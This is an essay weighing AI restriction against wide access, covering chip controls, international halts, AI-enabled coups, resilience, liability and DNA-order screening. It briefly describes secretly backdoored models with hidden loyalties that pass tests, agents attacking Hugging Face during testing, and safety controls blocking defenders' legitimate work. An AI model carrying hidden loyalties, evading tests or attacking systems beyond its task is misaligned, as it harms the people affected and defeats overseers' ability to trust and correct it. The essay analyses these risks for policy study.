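A single controller is safer than millions of holders only if it rarely abuses its power, loses what it guards or makes a serious mistake. Writers on AI disagree sharply about how likely such failures are. Some want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from nearly everyone, while others would spread AI widely and protect whatever attackers might target. Hardly any of them want one body to own all advanced AI, so they mostly disagree about how much restriction is worth its side effects.

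### The case for restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. It would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it helps attackers do catastrophic harm. It puts biology and critical infrastructure in the second category. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. Operators of power grids and water plants often leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because the machinery can't be stopped, the software's maker has closed or a newer version won't work with old equipment. The paper accepts that such flaws are much less of a problem in software that is updated frequently, such as Chrome.

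One proposal for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states is to track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, and inspectors would check that the chips' locations matched the records. A chip could also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if someone moved it to the wrong country. Developers would guard their model weights and screen for malicious users.

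*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence among great powers. It argues that if one country seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through espionage and covert tampering, then through open cyberattacks or even missile strikes if those failed. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction and holds that it already describes relations between the leading powers. It opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for AI because China would see the data centre from space and would not wait for the project to succeed. The paper supports restrictions on AI, but it rejects a monopoly as firmly as its critics do.

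Deterrence of this kind requires each side to recognise when the other has crossed a line. A missile launch is obvious, but AI training advances gradually and looks much the same from outside whatever the developer intends. A government could therefore bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, an idea they admit is speculative.

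Events since 2025 have also made the plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists harder to carry out. Chip controls have no effect on a model that a Chinese company has already published, and the best open models trail closed ones by only months. The plan can work only if China also stops its companies from publishing dangerous models. China's draft export ban of October 2026 was a step in that direction.

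### What an international halt would take

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) go further in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, asking what governments would need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They list 35 measures and grade how ready each one is. They find no technical obstacle to 15, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and shutting down chip factories. Another eight lack even a working prototype, including models that nobody can retrain and controls built into chips.

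One of their plans would pause production of advanced AI chips, which avoids most of the measures that aren't ready yet. Only a few dozen factories make such chips, and a rival government could use satellite images and electricity data to check that they had closed. Checking this is far easier than checking what a running chip is doing. They think a pause could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough.

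A pause that restricted only chips would not hold for long if researchers kept improving their methods. If the computing needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, as in an estimate Kembery cited, the chips already in use could do about 140 times as much after five years. A chip shortage would also slow the research, but perhaps not enough. Barnett and his colleagues therefore consider banning some lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. They hope to exempt home computers unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little hardware.

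Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that all this would greatly extend international authority over AI, but they argue that governments that wait will have to control far more machines and people. That is a good argument for counting chips now, because counting is cheap and a government can stop doing it. It is less persuasive for monitoring scientists, because a government that gained that power might not give it up when the danger had passed. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary halt would happen, because armies want the abilities it would forbid.

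### How central control can go wrong

The worst failure would be for the people in charge to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines this risk. Overthrowing a government has always required help from many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader might no longer need their cooperation.

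The Forethought report describes three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could keep its strongest abilities, which nobody else could match, to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. Or someone at a developer could secretly train a model to serve him. The model would behave normally in tests, and the army and other agencies would buy it. If it then helped to train its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them.

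No AI system can replace an army yet, so the danger lies mostly in the future. Hidden loyalty is the most plausible part of it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. A government that bought all its AI from one supplier would be especially exposed, because one corrupted model could be in every ministry.

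Davidson and his colleagues mostly suggest remedies that divide authority. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems. A government could do all of this without letting the public download the weights.

Central control can also fail through theft or error. Three people can keep a secret more easily than a thousand can, but a society that relies on the secret has less reason to prepare for a leak. A mistaken order affects everyone at once, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. When many services depend on a single model, attackers who find a flaw can use it against all of them.

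Licensing can entrench the companies that already have licences. New firms would need permission to compete, and small developers can less easily afford lawyers and compliance staff than large ones. Independent researchers would depend on the licensed companies for the deep access to models that safety research often requires. These are reasons to exempt small models and give outside researchers a right of access, but a licensing board would still have great influence over who could build the best models.

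Another danger is surveillance. A developer already stores and scans what its customers write, and a government that wanted to find every dangerous use would have to look at private work on rented chips or even personal computers. The blogger thedavidsj, who says he advised the US government on chip export controls, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that AI chips differ from uranium in this respect. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and governments can control uranium without watching what people do with the electricity. AI chips are themselves useful for almost everything. He spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses without invading other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

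He fears that whoever ran a strict worldwide system of chip controls could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, particularly while many democracies are weakening. Advocates of a slowdown usually compare a large risk of extinction with a short delay in AI's benefits. He argues that they leave out the risk created by the slowdown itself, which he thinks is probably the larger of the two.

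Barnett and his colleagues could reply that control will only become more intrusive if governments wait. A commenter on a related essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that uncertainty about technology doesn't rule out steering it, because people can often be fairly confident that a measure will reduce risk on balance. Both points have some force, but neither is a reason to think a strict regime would be safe from abuse.

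The essay is most convincing against systems that inspect what chips are doing. It is much less convincing against counting chips or recording who bought them, and thedavidsj accepts some export controls and identity checks. Nobody has a sound way to estimate whether a permanent dictatorship is more or less likely than an AI catastrophe, so his ranking of the two risks is a personal judgement, as is the opposite ranking.

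### Protecting the targets

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that safeguards inside a model cannot be the main defence. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from the fraud whether or not AI wrote the email.

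They reject non-proliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and a large state can easily afford to. Limits would therefore have to become stricter each year, and one leak or technical breakthrough could still defeat them. By then the market would be more concentrated and society less prepared.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and several competing regulators, but admit that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice suits most of their proposals, such as better cybersecurity and protection for whistleblowers, but not open models, because nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights.

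*AI as Normal Technology* also claims that existing defences against bioterrorism will be effective when terrorists use AI. The same type of defence may well help, but there may have to be much more of it. If AI made ten times as many people capable of an attack, defences that had stopped 90 per cent of attempts would have to stop 99 per cent to keep the number of successes the same. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. It nevertheless says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defenders will need to keep up with attackers.

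They have softened their position slightly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They agree that restricting access might help in the short run, but estimate that it can gain only a few months, so they think the urgent task is to use those months. They point out that programs that find software flaws automatically have been far better at it than unaided people for years, and that defenders benefited because the programs were free.

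Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports them. According to War on the Rocks, the company's security team tried to use commercial AI services to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but safety controls meant to stop attackers blocked the work, so the team used a Chinese model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since expanded verified access for defenders, which would solve this problem for firms that apply before they need it.

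The main problem with resilience is that someone has to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has been slow to help even where nearly everyone agrees. They blame a political system with too many opportunities to block action. A government that struggles to fund hospital security might also struggle to run a fair licensing system, but it can quickly issue an order to a few AI companies. That makes restriction tempting even where resilience would do more good.

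### Howard's case for openness

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that licensing AI development could create the danger it is meant to prevent. An AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to stop misuse is therefore to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But if AI becomes extremely powerful, people with the full model will have an enormous advantage. Ambitious people will try to steal it, build their own for about $100 million, or take over the companies and government offices that control it.

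Howard would regulate how people use AI, particularly in medicine and other risky fields, but not how they develop it. He would also make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He compares broad access to AI with the spread of education and the vote, which elites once thought too dangerous for ordinary people.

Some of his predictions have held up well. Developers now choose who may use their strongest models, and rivals have tried to copy those models through false accounts. He also predicted that limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce because volunteers could train models together on gaming cards. That prediction has held up less well, since most leading open models have come from companies with large numbers of specialised chips.

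A more serious problem with Howard's argument is his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model is inert until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and a law that covered only finished applications would not have applied to the attack.

### Whether AI is more like a gun than a nuclear weapon

In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (September 2023), Dean argued for wide access to AI. He wrote that nuclear weapons are safest in a few rational hands because both sides lose a nuclear war, but that people are safest when guns are common because an armed citizen can stop an armed criminal. He considered AI more like guns. Just as a defendant who faces a skilled prosecutor needs a lawyer, he argued, a person who faces a company's AI needs an AI that is about as good.

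In July 2026, Meta's chief executive made a more polished version of this case in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article calling for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (Zuckerberg, 2026). In a longer statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or everyone would have it. Meta has a commercial interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had long favoured open models but had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

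David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute answered Zuckerberg three days later in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026), which Open Forum also published as *Balance of terror*. He compared the argument to the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. Strategists spent decades trying to find a stable balance between two nuclear powers, he wrote, and nobody knows whether one exists among 8.3 billion people with superintelligent AI. Even if it does, the world might suffer terrible attacks before reaching it.

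Wroe also pointed out that Zuckerberg had made an exception for biological threats, which suggests that even Zuckerberg doesn't trust the balance where the danger is greatest. Wroe rejected the choice between giving everyone everything and letting a few people rule. Elected governments can regulate AI without keeping the best of it for themselves.

The evidence on guns favours Wroe, since allowing more people to carry them seems to have increased violent crime. But we can infer little about AI from it, because guns and AI protect people in different ways. A gun cannot stop a bullet already fired, and one person's gun does not protect a stranger in another city. A single AI model can find a flaw in a widely used program, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Dean's analogy therefore understates AI's value as a defence against hacking. It also understates the danger, because a gunman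 can kill only people near him, while a pathogen or a malicious program can spread.

Dean's comparison with lawyers is better. People who deal with a company's AI over an insurance claim or a tax bill would certainly benefit from a good AI of their own. That AI could be a hosted model or an open model with no unusual ability to do harm.

The security expert Bruce Schneier raises a different worry about equal access. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he notes that any doctor knows how to poison someone and many virologists know how to make a biological weapon, yet few use that knowledge to do harm. He thinks the long training that gives people such skills also gives them a code of ethics. The training probably also deters some would-be killers, since few people who want to kill at random will spend ten years qualifying first. AI can provide some of the skill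 without the ethics or the delay. Schneier doesn't expect developers' guardrails to solve this, because small open models will eventually give the same advice on people's own computers.

The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a matter of who has power, even though developers may be unable to control the systems at all. Spreading a model widely does nothing to solve that problem. If the model sometimes takes harmful actions that nobody requested, each additional copy is another chance for that to happen.

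### When defenders can keep up

Wide access is safer than restriction if defenders can find a weakness, repair it and get the repair to most users before attackers strike. For software, the period of danger is roughly:

time exposed = time to write a repair + time to install it − defenders' head start

Suppose a browser company needs one week to write a repair and two more for most users to install it. If everyone gets a new AI model on the same day, users are exposed for about three weeks, and a five-month head start for the company would remove that exposure. Now suppose the maker of a hospital device needs two months to write a repair and hospitals take three years to install it. The hospitals are exposed for 38 months without a head start and 33 months with one.

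| | Wide access is safer if | Restriction is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Defenders repair most flaws first, and the repairs reach small organisations | Flaws stay open for years, and restriction denies attackers good tools for long enough to matter |
| Biology | Materials, equipment and practical skill still stop most attackers, or general protection works against new pathogens | AI supplies much of the missing skill, and an outbreak spreads faster than people can respond |

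How much regulating AI would harm cyber defence depends on the target. *Cybersecurity*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, warns that premature regulation could keep the best models from the people who secure software. This is a fair concern for large software companies, which can use a new model at once. But *The Dual-Use Gap* asks who receives the defensive benefits. An attacker can use one method against thousands of weak targets, while each small business or local council has to fix its own mixture of old programs, and may have no security team to do so even if it has the same AI.

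The argument for restriction is stronger in biology. Companies designed Covid vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first large approvals came about eleven months later, and most of the world waited longer. Giving defenders a head start with an AI model would not have helped much, because nobody can begin testing a vaccine for a pathogen they don't know about. It would help more with general protection, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks. Even so, an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as AI advice, and governments can intervene there too.

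### Common rules without a single controller

Governments can agree on common rules and leave several bodies to enforce them. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who thinks most decisions about AI should belong to organisations that understand a particular field, such as professional bodies and universities. States would handle the few problems that those organisations can't, including the security of model weights and limits on dangerous capabilities. Chalmers accepts that this would not stop a few companies from making the best models. But those companies would have to satisfy many authorities, so they could not escape regulation by winning over just one.

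Whether several regulators are safer than one depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose three regulators judge independently, and each wrongly approves 5 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Approval a developer needs | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator, with no others | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Any one of three | 14 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
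| Two of three | 0.7 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| All three | 0.01 per cent | 27 per cent |

If approval from any one regulator is enough, developers can go to the most lenient, which is the weakness that GAO found in American licences for radioactive material. Requiring approval from two out of three reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because regulators would probably use the same tests and overlook the same dangers.

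Liability needs even less central direction. A law can make developers pay for harm their models help cause and let each company decide how to avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this suits AI better than trying to predict risks, though they note that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

Liability is also weak against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer stands to lose only $10 million on average, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover such a loss. A lawsuit would also be of little use against a foreign developer or a terrorist who expects to die.

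### Using a delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2025 that governments treat restriction as a way to gain time. The first company to give a model a new ability usually spends a great deal, but others can soon do the same for less money. Toner calls the period between when the first model has the ability and when the ability is widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can use this period to prepare, though they cannot make it last forever.

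This is a sensible compromise between restriction and resilience. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months could help defenders. Anthropic followed roughly this approach when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

A buffer is useful only if people know it has started and can finish preparing before it ends, so developers would have to tell governments promptly about new abilities. On cyber tasks the buffer now seems to be four to seven months. A software company can do a lot in that time, but a government that needs 18 months to pass a law would have to begin about a year before the ability appeared. For slow work, such as replacing old hospital equipment or improving ventilation, governments have to act on forecasts.

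### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is the clearest example of a control placed closer to the harm. Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from companies, and a terrorist with instructions for a biological weapon might need to do the same. The company could refuse the order whether the instructions came from a hosted AI model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

A company that screens its orders usually does so in three steps:

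1. Software compares the sequence in the order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist decides whether the sequence could really be dangerous.
3. The company checks who the customer is and why they want it, then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

American sellers of radioactive sources relied on a licence that the customer could forge, but a DNA company can also examine the order itself, so it does not depend entirely on the customer's honesty. This screening works alongside controls on AI. If an AI developer's safeguards stopped 80 per cent of attackers and screening independently stopped 90 per cent of the rest, 2 per cent would get through both. The true figure would be higher, because someone skilled enough to defeat one control is more likely to defeat the other.

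Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. But screening costs money and delays honest customers, so companies that skip it have an advantage. A customer who expects a refusal from one company can also try another. A common legal requirement would address both problems, and national authorities could enforce it without a world regulator.

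The United States has approached this through research funding. A framework the White House issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the August deadline passed without a new version. In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan again called for mandatory screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions, with real enforcement. Such a rule would not cover private buyers. A bipartisan Senate bill from early 2026 would have the Commerce Department regulate the sellers themselves.

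In December 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide law, as part of its Biotech Act, that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and check their customers. The European Parliament and the member governments must both approve it. Nearly everyone in the AI debate supports screening, including Hendrycks and his co-authors as well as Kapoor and Narayanan, so the slow progress is a bad sign for more controversial measures.

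Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI protein-design tools had exposed a weakness in it. They had privately told the suppliers, who fixed most of the problem before the researchers published. This was a small-scale adaptation buffer, and it worked because a few suppliers could update their software within months.

Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA in-house, so screening rules will have to cover those machines as well as companies that take orders. No screening rule would stop a scientist who already has a dangerous pathogen in the laboratory freezer. Governments still need background checks, locked storage and an accurate list of who holds which pathogens to guard against that.
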